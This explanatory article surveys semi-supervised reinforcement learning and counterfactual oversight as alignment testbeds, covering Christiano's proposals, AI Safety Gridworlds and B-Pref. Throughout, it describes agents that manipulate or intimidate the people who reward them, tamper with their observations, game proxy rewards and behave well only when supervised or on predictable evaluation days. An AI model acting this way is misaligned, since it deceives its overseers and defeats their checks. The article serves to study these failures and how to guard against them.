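# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a testbed for value learning

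## What is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and why was it proposed for alignment?

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning trains a program by reward but shows it the reward in only a few of its training episodes, while still evaluating it on all of them. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the setting in an informal essay in May 2016. He was addressing a problem in AI alignment, the effort to build systems that do what their designers and users want. The judgement that matters most is a careful person's considered view of what the system did, which is impractical to collect every time. The setting is also convenient for experiments. A researcher can hide most of the score in an ordinary video game from the program, then use the full score to measure how well the program worked out what it should have been doing.

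In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation (the screen of Space Invaders, say) and picks an action (move left, fire), and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, and the return is the total reward over that run. For an episode of *n* steps, the return is *G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, though many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The designer's intention affects this process only through the reward, so if the two differ, training favors actions that earn more reward even when the designer didn't intend them.

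Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a formula for reward, such as the score in a game. Most things people want done, like keeping an office tidy or giving a helpful answer, have no such formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the problem into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. The first part is a case of value learning, which means inferring what a person wants from evidence such as ratings, demonstrations or comparisons.

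The essay *Reward engineering* considers designers who can access the objective they care about by asking a person, but for whom it is impractical to ask often. It proposes training a second program to predict the person's judgements and using the predictions in their place. Such a predictor is called a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put a version of this into practice. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

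### Labelled and unlabelled episodes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, while its performance still depends on the reward from all of them. The paper credits much of its account to an essay by Christiano, who was also a co-author of the paper.

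Suppose the agent plays *N* episodes with returns *G*₁ to *G*_N. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if episode *i* is labelled, meaning that the agent sees its return *G*ᵢ, and 0 if it is unlabelled. The agent has its own observations and actions from every episode. The experimenter scores the agent on the average return over all *N* episodes, labelled and unlabelled.

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an unlabelled episode has a reward that counts towards the agent's evaluation, but the agent can't see it. This is easy to confuse with an episode that earned nothing. In many hard games, rewards are rare but visible, so a zero the agent sees is correct. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero would conclude that its best play was worthless whenever the episode was unlabelled.

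The experimenter can label episodes at random, showing the reward on one in ten, for example, or the agent can request labels for the episodes or moments whose reward would teach it most. When the agent makes requests, a good agent needs few of them and little total training time. Amodei and colleagues thought this second version was more interesting, and they also allowed for mixtures of the two.

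The obvious baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones. If one episode in ten is labelled, such an agent must play about ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards. The research problem is to do better by using the unlabelled episodes, ideally learning almost as fast as if every reward were visible. For example, an agent can learn that a shot destroys an enemy ship whether or not it sees the points. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a reward model on the labelled episodes and using it to estimate the rewards in the others, with less weight on uncertain estimates. The agent might also learn to identify salient events and ask about them. It could use every transition it has observed, with or without a visible reward, to improve its predictions of future return or its model of the environment.

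So far this is a problem about saving labels, of interest to anyone who trains robots. The case for alignment rests on something else.

### The reward button

Suppose the user of a household robot carries a button and presses it whenever the robot has done well. The ordinary approach is to treat each press as reward and train the robot to get as many presses as it can.

At first this works, because the user presses the button when the work is good. But training selects for anything that leads to presses, which may include nagging, hiding the broken plate, or getting hold of the button. A sufficiently capable robot might get the most presses by frightening the user. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that when a human is part of the reward loop, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that human to get its reward. The robot doesn't have to plot any of this, because training strengthens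 whatever behaviour often comes before presses, even if that behaviour is misleading.

In Christiano's alternative, the robot can still observe the button presses, but they are no longer its reward. The true reward is a slow, trusted evaluation, perhaps by a person who goes through the full record of the day, and it takes place for only a few episodes. Since most episodes have no evaluation, the robot has to rely on more readily available signs of how one would have gone. A press that the user gives freely is an excellent sign, but one that the robot extracts by nagging is a poor one. Nagging does nothing to raise the evaluation, and probably lowers it because the evaluator sees the nagging. It also spoils the robot's best source of information about what the evaluator would think. An agent that treats presses as evidence therefore has a reason not to manipulate the user, whereas an agent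 that maximises presses gains by doing so.

The robot still has an incentive to manipulate its reward, now by deceiving or intimidating the evaluator. If it can do so, the argument about the button applies again, so the scheme assumes that evaluation is reliable. People who examine only one episode in a thousand can evaluate it more carefully, spending an hour on it instead of a few seconds. More time isn't always enough, however, as Christiano shows with the example of an agent whose task is to paint an original picture. The agent can plagiarise after looking at one existing painting, but to catch it, the evaluator may have to compare the result with every painting there is. Even an evaluator who is cleverer overall may not know where the agent's action came from, though the agent does. Later formal work studied what an agent can still learn when its supposedly true rewards are themselves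 corrupt.

The scheme also assumes that the agent cannot tell in advance which episodes will be evaluated. If evaluations always happen on Mondays, a robot can get perfect scores by working honestly on Mondays, no matter what it does on other days.

The argument shows that an agent that really aimed at a high evaluation in every episode would leave the button alone, because that is the best policy under this reward. But only experiments can show whether a given training algorithm, with a given number of labels, finds that policy.

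### Counterfactual oversight

Christiano proposed counterfactual oversight, a scheme meant to secure the unpredictability. Developers usually build a learning system by collecting and labeling training data, training on it, and deploying the result. But the world drifts away from the training data, and the data may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano suggests drawing the training data from the system's actual work instead. The system makes its decision before a random draw determines whether a person will label that decision and feed the label back into training, so any case might become a training case.

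If *m*ᵢ is independent of everything the agent knows when it acts, then the labelled episodes are a fair sample of the rest, and the expected return is the same on both. An agent that behaves well on the episodes people check must therefore behave well, on average, on the others. This statistical guarantee depends on how random the choice of labelled episodes is. Christiano mentions a cryptographic random number generator as the extreme precaution, but doubts that anyone would really need one.

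Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes what appears to be an earlier form of the idea and shows how little supervision it could require. Each time an autonomous system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001% chance of heads. On heads, it consults a person, whose answer may arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. At that rate, a system making a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times a day. The probability cannot fall to zero, partly because the overseer would forget the job and partly because the predictor needs data, although a predictor with general knowledge may need little. For example, someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a box being dropped without ever seeing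 it happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to Christiano to study systems whose behaviour depends in this way on what a human operator would have done.

The guarantee has two limits. First, it concerns averages, so it gives little assurance about rare disasters. If people label one episode in a thousand and the agent causes a disaster in one episode out of ten thousand, a labelled disaster turns up about once in ten million episodes. Second, it holds only when labels are assigned at random. When the agent chooses which episodes to have labelled, they are no longer a fair sample, and an agent could in principle learn to ask mainly about its better work. Researchers like such requests because they reduce the number of labels needed, but a designer who also wants the honesty argument to hold has to keep some random checks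 that the agent does not control.

Christiano claimed that a good predictor narrows the possible causes of failure to a wrong prediction or a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. He did not claim that the scheme would contain a system determined to escape it. He wrote that every form of oversight requires the system to cooperate, and that the predictor is another component that can fail.

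### The price of an overseer

How rare the evaluations must be depends on the resources each one takes. If one evaluation takes *k* times the resources of running the agent for an episode, and a fraction *p* of episodes is evaluated, then oversight adds *p* × *k* units for every unit used to run the agent. Christiano gave the case of an overseer that takes ten times the resources of the policy. The designers can consult it on fewer than a tenth of episodes, since at exactly a tenth, oversight takes as much as running the agent and doubles the total. At one episode in a hundred, it adds 10%. In a sketch of a more ambitious training scheme, he hoped for an overseer that takes a thousand times the resources of the agent and is consulted once every ten thousand runs, which also adds 10%.

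The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't account for how much worse the agent becomes with such scarce rewards. In an online discussion, a reader asked Christiano whether he had any intuition that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would be competitive with the standard kind. The reader reasoned that an agent trained on a simple reward function can learn to model it accurately and search widely for actions that score well. If the reward instead comes from an overseer that takes ten times as many resources to run as the agent, the agent can build only a rough internal model of the overseer. Each candidate action also takes more resources to check, so the agent considers fewer of them and uses cruder rules of thumb. Another reader doubted that a handful of evaluations could contain enough information to determine a complicated reward.

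Christiano had remarked in the same discussion that even a tenfold slowdown might be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning altogether, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. That is a reasonable reply to someone who would rather train by imitation, but it doesn't address the sceptic's concern, which was competition from a developer content to optimise an easy-to-obtain, slightly wrong reward at full speed. Elsewhere, Christiano expected a sophisticated learner under counterfactual oversight to need about as much data as one with no supervision at all, but he offered this as a hunch, without experimental evidence.

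### Scalable oversight and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016 and gave the idea a place among problems that machine-learning researchers could start work on. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, and sometimes the objective is right but the agent learns badly from poor data or explores dangerously. In between lies the designer who knows the right objective, or at least knows how to measure it, and cannot afford to measure it often. Amodei and colleagues called the problem of getting safe behaviour in that middle case scalable oversight, and they offered semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for it. (They also discussed training from rough statements about behaviour in the aggregate, and hierarchies in which a top-level agent with sparse rewards sets frequent ones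 for its subordinates.)

Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would be a good way to check the robot's work, but nobody wants to answer every hour. More broadly, the objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, and no user will do that for each training episode.

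The robot can build a chain of proxies, which are signals that are easier to obtain than the true reward and predict it in some conditions but not others. From a few detailed evaluations, it learns that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation fairly well. From many such answers, it learns that a check for visible dirt, which takes almost no effort, predicts what the person will say. The robot then does most of its learning from the dirt check and needs very few detailed evaluations.

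Each link holds only under certain conditions, which the robot also has to learn. Visible dirt is a good measure of cleanliness only if nobody sweeps dirt under the rug. A robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt has reason to do that, or to switch off its camera. As in the button example, a robot rewarded by the detailed evaluation would gain nothing, because hiding the mess breaks the connection between the user's pleased reaction and that evaluation. Amodei and colleagues concluded that such an agent may have an incentive to communicate and be transparent, since it benefits from as much accurate, easily obtained feedback as it can get. They added that the true evaluation must be reliable, even if it is sparse.

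They thought an effective method might be a strong first step towards scalable oversight. They proposed starting with simple control tasks and Atari games, where the computer already keeps the score. Later experiments would use tasks with more complex rewards, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion. A person could supply the rewards for these directly if the agent learned from few enough of them.

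## How is an ordinary game turned into a test with hidden or degraded rewards?

Space Invaders keeps its own score, so an experimenter can hide the score from an agent just by placing a small program, called a wrapper, between the agent and the game. The wrapper forwards each of the agent's actions to the game, which returns the next screen and the points just earned. The wrapper logs the points and passes only the screen to the agent.

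The agent makes a feedback call to learn an episode's return. The wrapper looks up the return in the log, sends it to the agent and adds one to a count of labels. In a test with random labels, the wrapper instead randomly chooses which returns the agent sees. After training, the experimenter scores the agent from the log, which holds the reward for every episode. The wrapper doesn't change the rules of the game or the best way to play it, so if the same algorithm does worse with the wrapper than in the original game, the likely cause is the poorer feedback.

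For an unlabelled episode, the wrapper has to send a blank rather than a zero. The experimenter may also need to hide the score in the game's display. Space Invaders prints the score on the screen, so unless those pixels are blacked out, the agent can read it without making a feedback call. Such leaks can raise the hidden score of an agent that learned little from its labels. Sometimes the experimenter leaves the score visible on purpose, as an easily available signal that the agent should learn to use.

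A hidden score of 900 points is hard to interpret without baselines. Experimenters therefore run the same learning algorithm with every episode labelled, to see what it achieves with full information. They also run it with labels at the test's rate and discard the unlabelled episodes. An agent that does no better than this second run has gained nothing from its unlabelled episodes. Experimenters can give all the agents the same budget and compare their returns, or set a target return and compare the budget each agent needs to reach it.

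### The price of a label

Christiano's May 2016 essay used a single penalty, *N* + 1000*F*, where *N* is the number of episodes the agent plays and *F* is the number of those that are labelled. An unlabelled episode adds 1 to the penalty and a labelled one adds 1,001.

The table uses invented figures for three agents that end up playing equally well. The last column applies Christiano's weight. The column before it counts each label as only ten episodes, as in his simpler example, where the overseer uses ten times the resources of the policy.

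| Agent | Episodes (*N*) | Labels (*F*) | *N* + 10*F* | *N* + 1000*F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every reward | 20,000 | 20,000 | 220,000 | 20,020,000 |
| Sees 10% of rewards, ignores unlabelled episodes | 200,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 20,200,000 |
| Sees 1% of rewards, learns from unlabelled episodes | 60,000 | 600 | 66,000 | 660,000 |

At Christiano's weight, labels make up nearly all of the weighted total for the agent that sees every reward. The agent that ignores its unlabelled episodes still needs 20,000 labels, so it has to play ten times as long, but its total is less than 1% higher. The agent that learns from unlabelled episodes plays three times as many games as the fully labelled one, but its total is about a thirtieth as large.

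The weight of 1000 assumes that one evaluation costs as much as a thousand episodes, which is reasonable when a person judges a simulator. If an episode uses a tenth of a cent of computing, a label costs a dollar, enough to pay someone for a few minutes. On a physical robot the ratio can be far lower, because each episode ties up a machine and often an operator, and judging the result may take no longer than the episode. With a weight of 1, the total for the fully labelled agent in the table is 40,000, and the total for the sparing one is 60,600. The fully labelled agent has the lower total whenever the weight is below about 2, so a method that scores very well on Christiano's measure could be a poor choice for a physical robot.

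The formula also counts every label equally, whether the episode was short or long and whether judging it was easy or took an hour. It leaves out the computation used to fit a reward model and any damage the agent does while learning. Even the agent that uses fewer labels uses far more than Christiano's more ambitious hope of one evaluation per 10,000 runs, which would mean six labels for 60,000 episodes.

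### Ways to degrade a reward

The mildest change leaves the rewards intact but shows the agent fewer of them. The wrapper can reveal the return on a random tenth of Space Invaders games. It can also reveal a return only when the agent requests it, for a penalty, as the agent might after a game in which it tried hiding behind a shield. Requests can also cover less than a whole game. Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent asking how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then asking the same about a bigger ship.

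The wrapper can also hide the reward at every step, so that the agent has to learn from another kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents, for example, learned from comparisons between clips of their play.

The experimenter can also withhold rewards by environment. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a problem in which the reward is available in a small set of environments, and the agent has to succeed in a larger set where it can gather experience but sees no reward. In a game, the wrapper might show points on the first level and hide them on all the later ones. A robot faces the same problem when it trains in a laboratory full of sensors and then works in kitchens that have none. With this split, the labelled episodes are no longer a random sample of all episodes, so Christiano's statistical guarantee doesn't apply.

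Summing the reward over an episode hides when each reward arrived. The agent learns that it scored 415 points but not which shots earned them, so it has to work that out by comparing many games.

Noise makes the reward labels inaccurate. Suppose the wrapper adds a random error with a standard deviation of 100 points to each return, and one tactic scores 10 points a game more than another on average. Even ignoring the ordinary variation between games, the agent needs about 800 labelled games with each tactic to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 5 points, half the true difference. At Christiano's price, those 1,600 labels cost 1.6 million, so noise and scarcity are much worse together than either is alone.

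With enough data, an agent can average out random noise in its rewards, but more data won't correct a proxy reward. Suppose the wrapper rewards the agent for every shot that hits something, while the true reward counts only hits on enemy ships. For a beginner who aims at ships, the two agree fairly well. But an agent that trains heavily on the proxy can learn to shoot its own shields, which are large, close and stationary, and another ten thousand games with the same feedback will only reinforce this. To learn that hitting shields earns no true reward, the agent needs at least some access to the true reward, or a designer who has given it a reason to doubt the proxy.

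Amodei and colleagues also proposed Atari games in which the agent's own actions affect what it sees of the score. In one version, a small-scale form of the reward button problem, the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. In another, the agent has to take a special action, such as pausing the game, to see the score. If a pause uses up one of a limited number of moves, the agent has to judge when seeing the score is worth losing a move.

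A harder test gives the agent a series of reward estimates, each more accurate but harder to get than the last. In Space Invaders, the agent could always hear explosions, but it might have to pause to see the displayed score and make a feedback call to get the logged return. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn which sounds accompany gains and which accompany losses. It would use a few feedback calls to check the displayed score, use the score to learn what the sounds indicate, and then train mostly on the sounds. Like the cleaning robot that relies on visible dirt, the agent also has to learn when the sounds stop being reliable.

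### The experiments proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues started with what they called an extremely simple experiment. They proposed showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it learned nearly as quickly as it would with every reward visible. They suggested trying this on cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and on pendulum swing-up, in which the agent has to swing a hanging weight upright and hold it there. They thought the agent would quite likely succeed, because the rewards in these tasks have such a simple structure.

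That simplicity also limits what a success would prove. In the usual version of cartpole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, so the return is the length of the episode, which the agent can count. A designer who assumed that longer episodes were better could build an agent that needed no labels.

Their next step was to repeat the experiment on Atari games. They thought an agent that chose its own requests might need only a few well-chosen frames to infer how a game awards points, and could then learn to play with almost no supervision. They also described an easier version, in which the agent uses a few direct rewards to learn what the score display means, then relies on the display for nearly everything else.

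The same paper made a separate proposal about agents that tamper with their own perceptions. Earlier theoretical work had described a delusion box, which lets an agent distort what it observes so that it appears to be earning a high reward. An experimenter can attach one to any reinforcement learning environment, but Amodei and colleagues thought it would be more valuable to build worlds where the opportunity to tamper arises naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light around its own camera. The aim was to find agents that pursue the external objective and aren't fooled by distorted observations.

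OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems*, which announced the paper on 21 June 2016, mentioned that some of the paper's problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments. A year and a half later, DeepMind researchers introducing a larger suite described Gym's safety tasks as a few problems about interruptions and scalable oversight, all in the cartpole setting.

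### A visible reward and a hidden one

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented that larger suite. Each environment is a board of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced the nine environments to a wider public as a way to measure safe behaviour.

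Every environment has two reward functions. The agent sees the ordinary reward *R*, while the experimenter scores the agent on a hidden performance function *R*\*, which represents what the designer wanted. Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem when the two functions are identical, such as crossing a bridge over lava after the bridge has moved by one cell. When the functions differ, the environment poses a specification problem, and the visible reward is a proxy for *R*\*.

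In the boat race, the designer wants the agent to sail clockwise around a track. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden function measures its net clockwise progress. An agent that shuttles back and forth over one arrow earns the same visible reward as one that races properly, but makes no progress. In the tomato garden, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can walk from plant to plant watering them, or step into a cell with a bucket, which goes over its head and makes every tomato look watered. The hidden function counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

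In another environment, a coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. The short route to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty, but the agent receives the penalty only when the supervisor is present. The hidden function deducts the 30 points either way. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the tile only when supervised. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspection as one remedy, similar to counterfactual oversight.

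Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both earned high visible rewards and low hidden scores in the boat race and the tomato garden. Both also took the short route when the supervisor was absent, and in a fourth environment both pushed a box into a position from which nobody could move it back. The researchers expected these failures, since neither algorithm has a way to detect that its reward is wrong. They also needed a lot of tuning to get the agents to maximise even the visible reward, and they discarded the worst quarter of their runs to reduce the variance.

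One could object that the specification problems are unfair, because the agent cannot know what *R*\* contains and has no reason to prefer laps to shuttling if both earn the same reward. Leike and colleagues answered that designers will make such mistakes in practice, and that an agent should do what the designer intended when the stated objective is faulty. They also pointed out that ordinary training pushes an agent towards solving robustness problems but not specification problems. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

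The answer justifies using the environments to demonstrate failure, but not to test value learning, because an agent that never receives evidence about *R*\* can do well only by luck or through a preference that its designer built in, such as one for reversible actions. Leike and colleagues had wanted to include scalable oversight and reward learning, but left them out because they turned out to be harder to specify as gridworlds. They didn't explain the difficulty at length, but the small size of gridworlds is probably part of it. On a board of a hundred cells, an agent can ask about almost every situation, so labels are hardly scarce.

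If a feedback call were added, the boat could take a penalty to see its hidden score for one episode of shuttling and one of racing, which would give it enough evidence to tell the two apart. Leike and colleagues thought the specification problem would disappear if an agent could learn *R*\* from feedback, but they expected two difficulties to remain. The agent could exploit small errors in the learned reward, and in the garden it might still prefer the bucket, which corrupts the observations it learns from. They suggested letting the agent ask about hypothetical situations it hasn't visited.

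They also set conditions on any claimed solution. Designers mustn't tune an agent by looking at the hidden function, and an agent that learns from people mustn't get feedback on its behaviour in the environment used for evaluation. Even then, they wrote, a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists.

### Teachers with adjustable errors

Four years later, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for reward learning. It hides the reward from the agent completely and lets it learn from comparisons of short clips, as Christiano and colleagues had done with human judges. People are too slow for a benchmark that researchers will run hundreds of times, so earlier studies had often used a program that looked up the true reward and always preferred the better clip. Lee and colleagues considered such a perfect judge unrealistic, so they wrote a program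 whose faults an experimenter can adjust.

Their teacher adds up the true reward in each clip. If clip A has total *R*_A and clip B has total *R*_B, it prefers A with probability

P(A preferred) = exp(β*R*_A) / [exp(β*R*_A) + exp(β*R*_B)].

The number β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, its chance of picking the clip with more reward approaches 100%. At β = 1, it picks a clip worth 10 points over one worth 9 about 73% of the time, and over one worth 5 more than 99% of the time. The teacher therefore makes most of its errors when the clips are close in reward, as one might expect of a person.

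Lee and colleagues compared six settings of the teacher, changing one thing at a time:

- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.
- Stoc chooses with β = 1.
- Mistake works like Oracle but reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the right one is.
- Skip declines to answer when both clips earn too little reward.
- Equal calls a tie when the totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so a stumble 20 steps before the end has about 12% of the weight of a stumble in the last step.

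The Equal teacher's threshold for a tie depends on how well the agent is doing. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences that reuses some of these teachers, gives the threshold as 0.1 times the agent's average return, scaled down to the length of a clip. If an agent averages 400 points over 1,000 steps, two 50-step clips tie when their rewards differ by less than 2 points. A pair that was not a tie early in training can become one as the agent improves.

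The experiments covered two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, pressing a button and sweeping an object to a target. Lee and colleagues divided each agent's average true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as full access to the reward. For the robot arm, they used success rates instead of returns. The score can overstate what an agent has learned when doing nothing useful still earns points. If random movement earns 300 points and an agent with full access earns 1,000, an agent that has learned nothing scores 0.3.

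They tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method and a newer one, PEBBLE. PEBBLE trains the agent to behave in varied ways before collecting any comparisons, so that the teacher has something worth comparing. It also recalculates the rewards for all past experience whenever its reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm.

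The main finding was that both methods often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that sometimes give wrong answers, but fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose answers are correct when they give them. Only one in ten of Mistake's answers is wrong. The poor results with Stoc are more surprising, because the reward models in both methods assume a teacher who errs according to the same kind of formula. Evidently, modeling a teacher's errors correctly isn't enough when the answers are limited and many of the comparisons are close.

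On the four-legged walker, one of the harder tasks, agents learned more from Skip and Equal, the teachers that can decline to choose, than from Oracle. A plausible reason is that forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips trains the reward model on a difference that hardly matters. The result also means that experimenters can't rank teachers simply by how much they reveal about the true reward.

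The choice of comparisons also affected performance. On the four-legged walker, PEBBLE did best when the teacher compared pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain. The Equal teacher called more of these pairs ties, but the agents still earned higher returns than agents that received fewer ties. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour took longer than choosing at random and did no better. Scheduling more comparisons early or late in training brought no large gain over an even schedule.

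Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their agents received exact joint positions and frequent rewards, so the results may not carry over to camera images or rarer rewards. They also noted that no single fault models a real person, though experimenters can combine several. Another limit is that every teacher computes its answer from the true reward in the clip. A robot arm that only appears to press the button might fool a person watching from a bad angle, but it would get no credit from any of the teachers.

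## How well can agents learn when most rewards are withheld?

Simulated robots that used the records of their unlabelled episodes have learned almost as well from 700 human judgements as from a reward at every step. Results on Atari games are mixed. Language models that practise mathematics without access to correct answers tend to improve for a while and then get much worse.

### What an unlabelled episode contains

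Suppose an agent has played 1,000 games of Space Invaders and seen the points in 100 of them. It can still learn from the other 900 how shots travel and how enemy ships descend.

One way to use the unlabelled games is to train a reward model on the 100 labelled games, then use it to estimate the points in the others.

Another is to improve the agent's value estimates. Many algorithms keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move this estimate towards

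*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This is a Bellman update. In an unlabelled step *r* is missing, but *s*′ isn't. If the labelled games have taught the agent that a certain position leads to a high score, an unlabelled game can show it a new route to that position, and the updates carry the high value back along the route. The agent still needs some number to put in place of *r*, so in practice this method usually depends on a reward model too.

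The agent can also learn a model of the environment, which predicts *s*′ from *s* and *a*. It trains this model on all 1,000 games and needs the 100 labelled ones only to learn which outcomes earn points. It can then practise in this model, which helps most when real episodes are slow or expensive.

Amodei and colleagues listed all of these methods in 2016. They were most confident about reward prediction, because many reinforcement learning algorithms already had a component much like a reward predictor. Most of the best-known experiments since then have used reward prediction.

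### How a reward model fills in the gaps, and how its errors spread

The usual procedure is a cycle:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the experimenter labels a few of them.
2. A neural network *r̂* learns to predict the reward of each step. If the labels are returns for whole episodes, training makes the predictions for an episode's steps add up to its return, by minimising the sum of (*G*ᵢ − Σ*r̂*)² over the labelled episodes.
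3. The network assigns a predicted reward to every step, including those in unlabelled episodes.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predictions.
5. The new policy plays more episodes, the experimenter labels some of those, and the cycle repeats.

Errors enter the policy at step 4. Each prediction is the true reward plus an error, and the algorithm tries to increase the sum of the two. It can't distinguish a behaviour that earns more from one whose reward the network overestimates. Suppose there are 100 ways to play that all earn 50 points, and the network's predictions are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction will be about 75 points. If another way to play really earns 60, its prediction will usually be lower than that.

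The network's errors tend to be largest for behaviour unlike anything in the labelled episodes, and training pulls the policy towards such behaviour whenever the network predicts too high a reward for it. Step 5 is the main protection, because once the agent adopts this behaviour, it appears in new episodes, some of these get labels, and the predicted reward comes down. Without new labels, the policy can keep moving towards behaviour for which the network's predictions are unreliable.

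### Learning from a few hundred comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran this cycle in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, using comparisons between clips as the labels. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose between two clips, each one or two seconds long, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In parallel runs, a program made the choices instead by comparing the total hidden reward in each clip.

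The reward model consisted of several networks trained on different samples of the answers. The system mostly asked about pairs on which the networks disagreed. When fitting the networks, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, since people sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched an agent that saw the true reward throughout. These comparisons covered at most 1,400 clips, or less than 47 minutes of movement. With 1,400 computed comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to give credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, a form of reward shaping that gave the agent useful feedback sooner. Training on the learned reward was less stable and varied more between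 runs.

The true rewards in these tasks were simple functions of positions, distances and speeds, most of them linear. Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 computed comparisons were enough for agents to match or come close to agents trained on the full reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on comparisons eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

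Human answers were usually about as useful as computed ones, or somewhat less so. On many of the Atari games, a human-trained agent performed like one with 40% fewer computed labels. There were exceptions in both directions. In Qbert, the human-trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because a two-second clip of that game is hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so even the true reward taught it little. The human judges preferred clips with any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than the one with the true reward. (Christiano and colleagues ran each human experiment only once, so the individual results could owe something to luck.)

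"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model was trained only on the agent's early play, so it had no later evidence to correct it. On some tasks, asking about the pairs on which several reward models' predictions disagreed most was worse than asking about random pairs.

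In another variation, the reward model learned from the true total reward in each clip instead of from comparisons. This is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning as Christiano first defined it, since the labels are actual rewards. On the robot tasks, it worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. A test that shows real rewards on a few episodes could therefore make learning look harder than it is, if the reward model can't fit rewards that vary so much in size.

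### Rewards that are missing from whole environments

In Christiano's definition, labelled and unlabelled episodes come from the same task, whereas *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* separated them by environment. Its agents could practise without limit in the labelled settings, but those settings lacked variety. For example, a simulated robot modelled on a cheetah received rewards while learning to jump a 0.2-metre wall, then had to clear a 0.5-metre wall without any reward. A reward model must therefore extrapolate to situations unlike the labelled ones, which is harder than filling gaps among similar episodes.

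The S3G method begins with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled settings and records how the trained agent behaves there. In the unlabelled settings, it alternates between two updates. The first adjusts a learned reward function so that the recorded behaviour scores higher than the agent's current behaviour. The second trains the agent to score better on the adjusted function. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, but the demonstrations come from the agent's own earlier successes instead of a human expert.

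The method assumes that the trained agent produces a sequence τ of situations and actions with probability proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), where *R*(τ) is the sequence's total reward. Sequences with higher reward are exponentially more likely, so the agent's recorded behaviour is evidence about the reward that produced it.

The table gives success rates across labelled and unlabelled settings. Reward regression means fitting a reward model to the visible rewards and then training on its predictions.

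| Task | Labelled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
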